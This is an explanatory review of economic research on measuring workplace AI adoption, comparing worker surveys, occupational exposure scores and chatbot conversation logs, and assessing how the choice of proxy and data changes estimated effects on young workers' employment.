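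An exposure score gives everyone in an occupation the same number. A study can use it to compare accountants with roofers, but not to show that workers who use AI earn more or keep their jobs longer than colleagues who don't.

### Receptionists and chief executives

To find the largest misses, Bick and colleagues fitted a line that predicts each occupation's adoption rate from its ζ score.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use | Gap (points) |
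|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% | −46.4 |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% | −44.2 |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% | −33.6 |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% | +27.3 |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 20.6% | 49.0% | +28.5 |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% | +41.2 |

Receptionists and chief executives have almost the same exposure score, so the line predicts similar rates of AI use, 54 out of 100 receptionists and 52 out of 100 executives. The survey found about 8 receptionists and 80 executives. A study that used the score to measure adoption would treat the two jobs as equally affected, even though executives were about ten times as likely to use AI.

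Part of the executives' gap comes from the method. Reported use goes up to 87 percent, while the highest prediction among the published misses is 61 percent, so predictions will tend to look too low for occupations where nearly everyone uses AI. That doesn't explain why reported use differed by 72 points between two jobs with the same prediction.

### What it costs to adopt

Bick and colleagues explain the misses with a simple rule. A worker uses AI for a task if

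g ≥ μ + ξ + ε

where g is the gain from using it. On the other side are three costs: μ (mu) is the barrier that anyone doing the task would face, such as a confidentiality rule, ξ (xi) is the worker's own barrier across all tasks, such as a lack of computer skills, and ε (epsilon) is whatever is left. At best, an exposure score measures g.

Suppose AI could save a clinic receptionist and a chief executive two hours a week each on letters. The receptionist would spend 1.5 hours removing patients' details from the prompts and another hour learning the tool and checking its drafts, which is more time than AI would save. The executive would spend only one hour, because an assistant would check the drafts and there would be no patient data to remove. Only the executive would adopt AI, even though both have the same exposure to it.

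For clerical jobs, the researchers suggest that μ is high because of standard procedures, compliance rules and private data, and that ξ may be high because workers have limited technical skills or little to gain personally. They attribute unexpectedly high use to autonomy, which is sensible for executives but hard to believe for laundry workers. Some occupations' rates may be based on as few as 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Even that margin can't explain the gap for construction equipment operators, and I suspect miscoded jobs or careless answers.

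The RPS doesn't ask about employers' rules or autonomy, so these explanations are guesses that fit the misses. Better evidence on barriers to use comes from Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes, which is the Eloundou threshold, only about 23 percent planned to use it in the next two weeks. The main barriers workers reported were employers' restrictions and a need for training.

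The personal barrier, ξ, seems to matter a great deal. In the RPS, the task alone explains 11 percent of the variation in whether people use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13 percent, but adding a separate effect for each worker raises it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others in similar jobs hardly use it.

Bick and colleagues think this is partly because people who learn to use AI for one task find it easier to use for the next. Users with at least six months' experience used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, but early users may have been keener to begin with. To account for this, the researchers predicted each worker's AI use in other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. With this method, a 10-point rise in use in other tasks was associated with a rise of 5.5 to 7 points for the task in question.

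That result assumes that, within a broad occupational group, people who like AI don't choose jobs with more AI-friendly tasks. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to 1.3 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is too imprecise to support or contradict the theory.

### A weaker link in Germany

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a German employee survey linked to administrative records. Exposure alone explained just 14 percent of the variation in AI use between occupations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

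Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that adoption depends both on whether AI can do a task and on whether it is cheaper than the particular worker. If AI can draft a letter for 3 euros, including the time to check it, it is too expensive to replace the drafting of a clerk who earns 20 euros an hour and writes ten letters an hour, at 2 euros each. It would save money for a lawyer who writes at the same speed but earns 90 euros an hour, or 9 euros a letter. Their index combines exposure, workers' productivity relative to their pay, and the cost of using AI for each task. It explained almost 60 percent of the variation, and differed substantially from exposure alone for about 30 percent of workers.

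Some of that improvement is built in, because the cost of using AI was inferred from which workers had adopted it. An index that draws on adoption data should fit those data better than a score that doesn't. Predicting adoption in a later survey would be a harder test.

The German survey also uses a broader measure than the RPS. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's 2024 round, which covered all AI, including robots and diagnostic software, and counted people who used it "rarely". By that definition, 64 percent of employees used AI, compared with about 31 percent in the RPS in November 2024. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap. Only about 20 percent of the German employees used AI often or always.

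Its sample avoids the problem of an online panel, because the researchers drew names from official employment records and interviewed people by web or telephone. But only about 10 percent of the 98,049 people sampled took part. The sample also included only people who had a job in mid-2021, so it misses those who started work later, who may be among the keenest users.

About a third of the German users said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Those workers make up roughly 21 percent of all employees, which is within the 10 to 27 percent range that Arntz and colleagues cite for the share of German firms using AI. Firm and worker surveys may therefore disagree partly because many workers found the tools themselves.

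### Hours, hidden AI and time saved

Workers who say in the RPS that they use generative AI for work may send it one prompt a month or use it all day. In November 2025, 41 percent said they used it for work, but Allen reports that only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* describes a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, in which 50 percent used AI and 13 percent used it daily. The two surveys differ by 9 points on any use but only 1 point on daily use, so disagreement about adoption may be largely about whether to count occasional users.

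Estimates of weekly use differ more. The RPS found 35 percent, whereas *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports 28 percent from a study by Gallup and two partners.

Workers spent 6.3 percent of all working hours using generative AI in May 2026. The 45.2 percent who used it at work spent about 14 percent of their time on it, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Their average weekly hours of use have been flat since November 2024, so total use grew because more people used AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* says that workers are using the tools "more often", which is true of the workforce as a whole but not of the average user. The average could stay flat even if experienced users do more each year, provided new users start with very little.

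People can report only the AI they notice. Someone who types prompts into ChatGPT will say they use AI, but someone whose email program suggests sentences may not. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. This is slightly too strong, because some respondents may also say they use AI when they don't, to seem up to date or to finish the survey quickly.

The question also misses AI that works in place of an employee. If a clinic installs an AI system to answer its phones, the receptionist can truthfully report not using AI, even though the system has taken over part of the job. Low reported use among receptionists and customer service staff is therefore weak evidence that AI has not affected their work.

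Time savings are even harder to measure, because workers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Their answers for May imply savings of 2.2 percent of all working hours, or about 21 minutes for every hour spent using AI. In August the figures were 2.1 percent and 24 minutes. Nobody has checked these estimates against records of what the same workers produced. Workers may spend the time they save on more work, better work or longer breaks.

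## Reading AI use from chat logs

Workers' survey answers depend on what they remember and recognise as AI. Chatbot companies can instead examine the conversations they hold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted samples of their users' conversations into O\*NET tasks and published the results, which economists now use to measure how much AI each occupation uses. The logs record real use, but each company's logs cover only its own customers, and the sorting software usually infers people's work from the text alone.

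### From conversations to occupations

Anthropic's software turns each conversation and each O\*NET task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matches the conversation to the closest task. According to Bick and colleagues, OpenAI sorts single messages into 332 broader O\*NET activities, using the ten previous messages as context. Microsoft sorts whole Copilot conversations into the same activities and divides the weight equally when a conversation fits several.

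Anthropic gets from tasks to jobs by adding up the conversations matched to each occupation's tasks and dividing by the total. Microsoft scored how applicable AI is to each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1, using about 200,000 conversations from September 2024. OpenAI's public occupation figures cover only five broad groups of jobs.

These choices affect the counts. If somebody asks for a letter and then for nine changes to it, Anthropic and Microsoft record one conversation, while OpenAI records ten messages. Even with a common unit, the number of chats doesn't measure adoption. Bick and colleagues break it into three parts:

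chats about a task = task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

Suppose report writing makes up 10 percent of all work and debugging 2 percent, and 40 percent of the people who do each task use AI for it. A report takes one chat and a bug takes 15. Report writing then produces 0.10 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.04 units of chat, and debugging produces 0.02 × 0.40 × 15 = 0.12. Debugging produces three times as many chats, although adoption is the same for both tasks and people do far more report writing.

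### Massenkoff and McCrory's measure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, reduced this problem by asking only whether a task has enough use to count. Their measure, which they call "observed exposure", estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. Despite its name, it is closer to adoption than to exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write the score for each task as

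task score = (at least 100 work-related uses) × (Eloundou score of at least 0.5) × automation weight

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The uses come from August and November 2025 and include work-related conversations in the Claude app and traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. A hundred uses is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, which implies a total of about 4 million. The automation weight is 1 if users hand the whole task to Claude, 0.5 if Claude only assists them, and between 0.5 and 1 for a mixture. An occupation's coverage is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes.

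Take an invented travel agent.

| Task | Share of time | Uses | Eloundou score | Automation weight | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write itineraries | 30% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer routine emails | 20% | 800 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare fares | 25% | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advise stranded customers by phone | 25% | 300 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Coverage is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.35. Ten more fare comparisons would raise it to 0.475, but another 5,000 itineraries would leave it unchanged.

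In the real data, computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in jobs with no coverage. For computing and mathematical jobs as a group, coverage is 33 percent, while the Eloundou scores give 94 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude from such gaps that "AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability".

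The measure doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The RPS found in late 2024 that 12 percent of people who used AI at work used Claude, against 73 percent for ChatGPT, so a task missing from Claude's logs may be common elsewhere. The automation weight also creates part of the gap. If people used Claude for every task in a job, but always as an assistant, the job's coverage would be only 50 percent.

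The same problem affects their comparison of workers. They found no clear rise in unemployment since ChatGPT's release among the most exposed quarter of workers relative to those with zero coverage. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant. Workers with zero coverage may use other companies' AI, and if it affects their jobs too, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

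### Why the feasibility filter is circular

The second bracket in the formula sets use to zero for tasks that the Eloundou scores rate as infeasible, which makes it hard to test the scores with this measure. Suppose the scores rate five of ten tasks as feasible, and people use Claude for three of those five and for two of the other five. The scores predict use rather badly, since the rates are 60 percent and 40 percent. After the filter, the rates are 60 percent and 0. A test on the filtered data can therefore detect scores that are too high, but not scores that are too low.

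Much of the agreement is nevertheless real. Tasks with an Eloundou score of at least 0.5 make up only about 55 percent of all tasks but account for 97 percent of Claude use, so the filter discards just 3 percent of use. It could still affect many tasks, because 3 percent of 4 million uses is 120,000, and a task needs only 100 to pass the threshold.

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) avoided the filter by comparing exposure scores with the raw Claude usage of 586 occupations. The Eloundou scores had rank correlations of about 0.6 with usage, whether people or GPT-4 did the rating. Mouchel and colleagues got 0.70 with the filtered measure. The filter may explain some of that difference, but the two comparisons also used different occupations and data from different dates.

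Ordinary correlations in Adhikari's data were much lower, between 0.22 and 0.36 for all seven measures tested. Programmers and software developers alone accounted for more than 13 percent of usage, and no exposure score is spread nearly that unevenly across occupations. The scores are therefore better at ranking occupations by Claude use than at predicting how much Claude each one uses.

### Whose conversations are in the logs

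Programmers account for a far larger share of the logs than of the workforce. Yin and Ogut compared the occupational mix of Claude conversations in February 2026 with that of US employment. "Consumer" here means the Claude app, and "enterprise" means businesses' direct connections to the model.

| Occupation group | Employment | Consumer Claude | Enterprise Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
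| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transport and moving goods | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two channels give different pictures of office work. Adhikari, using early 2025 data, found that clerical jobs used Claude less than their exposure predicted, and attributed this to rigid systems and compliance rules. By 2026, office work made up a larger share of enterprise traffic than of employment. Some clerical use of AI may therefore run through employers' software, where a study of the consumer app would miss it.

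Yin and Ogut want to measure exposure, so they treat the difference between the logs and the workforce as an error. For a study of adoption, some of that difference is useful information about who uses AI. In the RPS, 55 percent of computing workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, compared with 10 percent of food workers. But computing has more than 100 times as many Claude conversations per worker as food service, so adoption explains only part of the imbalance. Heavier use per person and programmers' preference for Claude probably explain much of the rest. Some of the "computing" conversations must also come from people in other jobs, such as a biologist fixing a script.

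### Ten versions of one regression

To find out how much the choice of log matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression with ten measures of exposure. The data covered 13.1 million yearly observations of American workers from 2015 to 2024. The outcome was whether a person had a job, and the "after" period was 2023 and 2024. The table shows the change in employment, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

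| Measure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory, as published | −0.139\* | −0.003 |
| The same, with February 2026 conversations | −0.155\* | −0.001 |
| The same, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Consumer Claude, December 2024 | −0.116\* | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude, August 2025 | −0.163\* | −0.072 |
| Consumer Claude, February 2026 | −0.222\* | −0.162\* |
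| Enterprise Claude, August 2025 | −0.144\* | −0.062 |
| Enterprise Claude, February 2026 | −0.152\* | −0.061 |
| Copilot | −0.191\* | −0.161\* |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110\* | −0.036 |

Yin and Ogut report that the ten coefficients differ by a factor of 1.9, but that figure fits only the eight measures without reweighting, whose coefficients range from −0.116 to −0.222. Across all ten, the largest coefficient is 22 times the smallest. The rows also differ in sample as well as in log. Some measures cover fewer occupations, so the number of observations ranges from 8.6 to 12.3 million.

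Even within one product, the estimated effect depends on which data release a researcher uses. It is almost twice as large with the consumer data from February 2026 as with the data from December 2024. The two releases rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool for programmers, between the two releases.

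Yin and Ogut applied Massenkoff and McCrory's formula to each channel's conversations separately. In all three releases that separate the channels, the coefficient was negative for consumer data (between −0.076 and −0.098) and positive for enterprise data (between +0.015 and +0.055). Both channels use the same models and sorting software, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference in sign to who the users are.

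The evidence for a reversal is weak. None of the positive estimates is statistically significant, and the raw enterprise shares in the table gave negative coefficients, as the consumer shares did. Besides having different users, the channels involve different work and give the sorting software different amounts of context. For example, a person might chat about a spreadsheet, while a program might send Claude thousands of support tickets.

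The pandemic is a bigger problem. People in jobs with low scores, which are mostly done in person, lost work in 2020 and 2021 and then recovered. With those years in the "before" period, the recovery looks like a relative decline in exposed jobs. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 cuts the published measure's coefficient from −0.139 to −0.003. The two channels also swap signs in two of the three releases and agree in the third. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the parallel-trends test, with no measure failing in one place and six failing in another. These regressions show that the choice of log can change an estimate, but they are poor evidence about what AI did to employment.

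### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut's correction starts from how over-represented an occupation is in the logs:

ψ = occupation's share of conversations / its share of employment

They then divide the occupation's exposure score by ψ (psi). For computing jobs, ψ is 32.3 / 3.4 = 9.5. A programming job with a score of 0.40 would have an adjusted score of 0.40 / 9.5 = 0.042.

The correction adjusts for which occupations appear in the logs, but not for which tasks workers in those occupations bring to the chatbot. Yin and Ogut have to assume that both kinds of selection push the estimate in the same direction to claim that the true effect lies between the original estimate and the reweighted one. This is plausible if early adopters also start with the tasks AI does best. It could be wrong if programmers use other tools for easy code and bring Claude only the hard problems. Checking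 the assumption requires data on how a representative group of workers divides its time among the same tasks.

Reweighting shrinks the coefficient for Massenkoff and McCrory's measure by 93 percent and the one for Copilot by 42 percent. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller drop for Copilot because its mix of users is closer to the workforce. However, two cases are only a weak test, and without the pandemic years, the first measure shows almost no effect for reweighting to reduce.

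The 93 percent probably also reflects overcorrection. Dividing by ψ assumes that 9.5 times as many conversations make a score 9.5 times too high, but in Massenkoff and McCrory's formula, extra conversations stop raising the score once a task has 100 uses. Over-representation does help rare tasks reach that threshold, so some correction is reasonable, but not by the full ratio. A food-service job with a score of 0.04 and a ψ of 0.08 would rise to 0.50, about 12 times the programmer's new score. In the real ranking, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers move to the top.

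The correction removes all information about AI from raw conversation shares, because dividing an occupation's share of conversations by ψ gives its share of employment.

Yin and Ogut also tested a result that Massenkoff and McCrory offer as partial validation of their measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly slower job growth to 2034 in occupations with higher coverage. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage is associated with 0.70 percentage points less growth over the decade, or 0.38 after reweighting. Copilot's scores give 1.50 points less growth, but ChatGPT's data, extended from five job groups to all occupations, give 1.74 points more, and AI use reported in the RPS gives 1.67 points more, so the sign depends on the source. The validation was already weak because such projections have added little to extrapolating past trends, as Massenkoff and McCrory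 themselves say.

### What the survey and the logs disagree about

To compare the logs with the RPS, Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of the AI-assisted tasks workers reported. Across the 332 activities, the survey's shares had a correlation of 0.34 with Anthropic's data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations among the companies' data were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

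Rank correlations were higher, from 0.35 to 0.69, because a few huge categories cause most of the disagreement. The table shows the largest activity in each source.

| Activity | RPS | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose job includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
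| Gather information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit text. O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. When a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks ChatGPT to tighten it, the correct O\*NET task is drafting legal documents. The sorting software has no data on the user's occupation, so it assigns the label that fits the words, "edit written materials".

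The mistake grows when researchers convert tasks into occupations. Suppose 100 chats are requests for editing help, five from professional editors and 95 from lawyers, nurses and managers. If the software labels them all as editing, the conversion assigns all 100 to the few occupations whose task lists include editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares built this way are probably inaccurate. This error is separate from the one Yin and Ogut studied and would remain even if a chatbot's users matched the workforce perfectly.

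With nine groups of activities instead of 332, the survey's correlation rises to 0.56 with Anthropic's data and 0.58 with OpenAI's, but only to 0.20 with Microsoft's. The OpenAI and Anthropic data then correlate at 0.94. This suggests that those two logs measure broad kinds of activity, such as writing, fairly reliably, and exact tasks much less reliably.

The survey is also an imperfect standard, so some of the disagreement would remain even if the software sorted every chat correctly. The survey lists only ten tasks per occupation, so most people who edit cannot report it. It also counts a task once whether somebody uses AI for it every hour or every week, while the logs count every chat. The Anthropic data in the comparison date from March 2025, before any of the survey rounds.

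### Where logs do better than surveys

The logs are far larger than any survey. Massenkoff and McCrory had data on about 4 million uses, while a round of the RPS covers about 3,700 workers, with only a handful in many occupations. Anthropic's data also cover five periods between December 2024 and February 2026, close enough together to show how use changes after a new product appears.

The logs contain details that workers could hardly report from memory, such as whether they handed over a whole task or went back and forth with the chatbot. They also capture AI that runs without an employee prompting it, which surveys of workers miss. Massenkoff and McCrory find that the main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in traffic from businesses' own software.

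All of this detail is about active users. The published shares don't show how many people in an occupation use the product, or how many have never tried it. If half of the paralegals who use Claude stopped and the other half doubled their use, paralegals' share of conversations would stay the same.

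## How the choice of proxy changes estimated effects on jobs

Two studies of AI and American jobs seem to contradict each other. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a 19 percent shortfall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found almost no effects. The choice of proxy can't be the main reason for the difference, because both studies tried the Eloundou scores and the Felten index.

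The table compares them with three other studies.

| Study | Proxy for AI | Data | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Eloundou scores, Claude logs | US payrolls, 2021–26 | Employment by age | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, no similar gap for experienced workers |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Five exposure measures | CPS, to early 2025 | Unemployment, leaving work, changing jobs | Little or no difference |
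| Dominski and colleagues | Rise in exposure since before ChatGPT | CPS, 2023–26 | Employment by age | About 8% fewer workers under 30 per standard deviation, no clear change overall |
| Lambert and Schindler | Eloundou scores, alongside remote work | Online profiles in four countries, 2017–25 | Junior share of new hires | AI estimate shrinks by more than two thirds |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Reported adoption | Danish surveys linked to official records | Earnings and hours | Little effect after two years |

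Only Humlum and Vestergaard compared people by whether they had adopted AI. The other four studies compared occupations, so other differences between office and manual jobs could affect their results.

### The 19 percent gap

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their Eloundou scores, which they calculated from GPT-4's ratings, with half credit for tasks that need extra software.

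Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore ended with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent in the whole sample.

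The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more of them left. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13 and then 16 percent, came from regressions that compared workers within the same firm. The simpler measure above would have given 15 percent in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by 4 points in about a year, although comparing the headline figures would give 6.

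Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI. They treat the gap as an early warning and report several results that weaken the case for a causal interpretation, the most important of which comes from adding controls. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind their employment in the least exposed group. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

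| Control | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9\* | −19.3\* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8\* | −17.4\* |
| Remote work | −15.2\* | −18.5\* |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education removes between half and two thirds of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But the pandemic also disrupted the education of people who are now in their early twenties, and if that caused part of the gap, the control is right to remove it. They treat the estimates with and without the control as a range, which is sensible because no one can tell from the payroll data which explanation is correct.

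Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but the control is weaker than that result suggests. It is itself a proxy, based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, mostly on industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing of the hiring slowdown fits AI badly. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, they and another team found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT was released.

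Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed group early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. If the end of the boom explained the whole decline, relative employment should have stopped falling then, but it kept falling for more than three years. This is a good argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but a weaker one against a lasting change such as remote work.

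### Why unemployment rates show so little

Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the CPS to check whether exposed workers were losing jobs, leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed on the Felten index, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. They found no sign that exposed workers were leaving work or changing occupation more often than before.

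The choice of proxy made a small difference to Eckhardt and Goldschlag's estimates. With three of the five measures, they detected no difference in unemployment trends between the most exposed workers and everyone else. With the other two, both rated by language models, unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers, by about 0.2 percentage points using the Eloundou scores rated by GPT-4 and about 0.3 points using a similar measure rated by GPT-3.5. Eckhardt and Goldschlag regard these differences as very small, and they are very small compared with a gap of 19 percent.

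The choice of outcome affects the estimates far more than the choice of proxy does. Suppose an insurer hires 100 people straight out of school each year to replace departing claims clerks, and then stops hiring. A year later it has 100 fewer young clerks. The people it didn't hire may be working in shops or looking for their first job. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so none of them counts as an unemployed clerk, and the unemployment rate for clerks stays the same. A fall in hiring can therefore produce a large employment gap in payroll data without changing unemployment rates by occupation, even among young workers.

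Estimates also depend on which ages a study covers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment in exposed jobs by less than 2 percent. A study of all workers could easily miss a drop that small.

The choice of period may also have begun to affect the result. SIEPR reran Eckhardt and Goldschlag's calculation with data into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. The brief concludes that unemployment is not rising faster among exposed workers. That is correct for the whole period, but the gap between the two groups has almost closed. Compared with the original figures, the new ones imply that since early 2025 unemployment has risen by nearly half a point among the most exposed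 workers and hardly changed among the least exposed. This comparison is rough, and the half-point rise could have many causes, but the original finding looks less secure than it did in 2025.

### The same scores in a national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the CPS, to see whether ADP's firms are typical. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. The proxy, age group and period were the same in both, so the difference must come from the data.

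Most of the difference between the ADP and survey estimates comes from a few industries. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources agree closely. Young people's employment growth was 23.1 points lower in the most exposed jobs in ADP and 21.3 points lower in the survey. In education, health and public administration, it was 7.4 points lower in the most exposed jobs in ADP but 24.5 points higher in the survey. These last three industries employ 24 percent of young workers in the survey but under 16 percent in ADP.

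The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey, partly because it revised its estimates of immigration. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's. The 19 percent figure therefore describes ADP's firms, not young Americans as a whole. Some of the jobs missing from those firms may have moved to new or smaller businesses that ADP covers poorly.

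### Using the rise in exposure instead of its level

Dominski and colleagues argue that the level of an exposure score is the wrong variable, because it partly reflects lasting features of a job, such as how much of it involves a computer. They rated every O\*NET task at four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, models that reason step by step, and agents. At each stage, three language models estimated the percentage of time AI could save (A), the percentage of the work it could finish alone (B), and the percentage where people keep an advantage (C). The score is

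(A + B + (100 − C)) / 3.

An invented bookkeeping task might have A = 20, B = 5 and C = 80 before ChatGPT, and A = 70, B = 50 and C = 30 with agents. Its score would rise from 15 to about 63, and the study would use the 48-point difference. In the real data, the score rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 9 for dishwashers.

The study's case for this approach is that changes in exposure predict adoption better than levels do. The change from the first stage to the last has a correlation of 0.71 with AI use reported in the RPS, compared with 0.57 for the level at the last stage. But the change outperforms only the study's own levels. The Eloundou version that gives full credit for extra software predicts use about as well as the change does. The change and the final level are also very similar, because scores before ChatGPT were low almost everywhere. Based on the spreads that Dominski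 and colleagues report, the correlation between the two should be roughly 0.9.

With this proxy, the CPS shows that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. The estimates for older workers were close to zero, and a comparison that ended before ChatGPT's release showed no such pattern. Unemployment among the young didn't rise, which again suggests less hiring.

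The estimated effect for all workers was a 1.9 percent fall in employment, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8 percent fall among them would lower the total by 2 percent. The same dataset can therefore show no clear effect on total employment and a sizeable effect on young workers.

The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, which implies about 19 percent fewer young workers in the most exposed quarter relative to the least. The match with the ADP figure is partly luck, because Dominski and colleagues include everyone under 30, while in the ADP data the gap among 26- to 30-year-olds was small.

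Their results also qualify the popular account of who is most affected. Office and administrative jobs account for 42 percent of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computing jobs, where exposure rose most, account for 2 percent. The decline was about 10 percent among young people without a degree, and smaller and statistically insignificant among graduates. The ADP payroll data fit this pattern better than the attention to young software developers would suggest. They show only modest differences by exposure in occupations where most workers have degrees, and leaving out computing jobs hardly changes the overall result.

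Dominski and colleagues also controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation and its mix of age, sex, race and region. A similar control greatly reduced the ADP estimate, but here the decline remained, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to education.

The size of the decline is less certain. Three-year comparisons that end in 2025 give estimates of 3 to 5 percent. The estimate rises from about 3 percent for the period ending in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 percent for the period ending one quarter later. AI agents were spreading at the time, which might explain the increase, but the CPS has few young people in most occupations, so a jump that large between neighbouring quarters may be mostly noise.

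### Remote work, with the same two proxies

Lambert and Schindler found that most of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring disappeared once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that regression with ADP data and the same AI and remote-work scores, and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, per standard deviation of exposure.

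| | Online profiles, 2023–25 | ADP payrolls, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| AI exposure, controlling for remote work | −0.41 | −1.52 |
| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| Remote work, controlling for AI exposure | −1.42 | +0.59 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but acknowledge that the two studies also define "junior" differently. In the online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, a data company judged seniority from job titles and work history. The ADP version uses age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job would therefore count as junior in the profile data but not in the ADP data.

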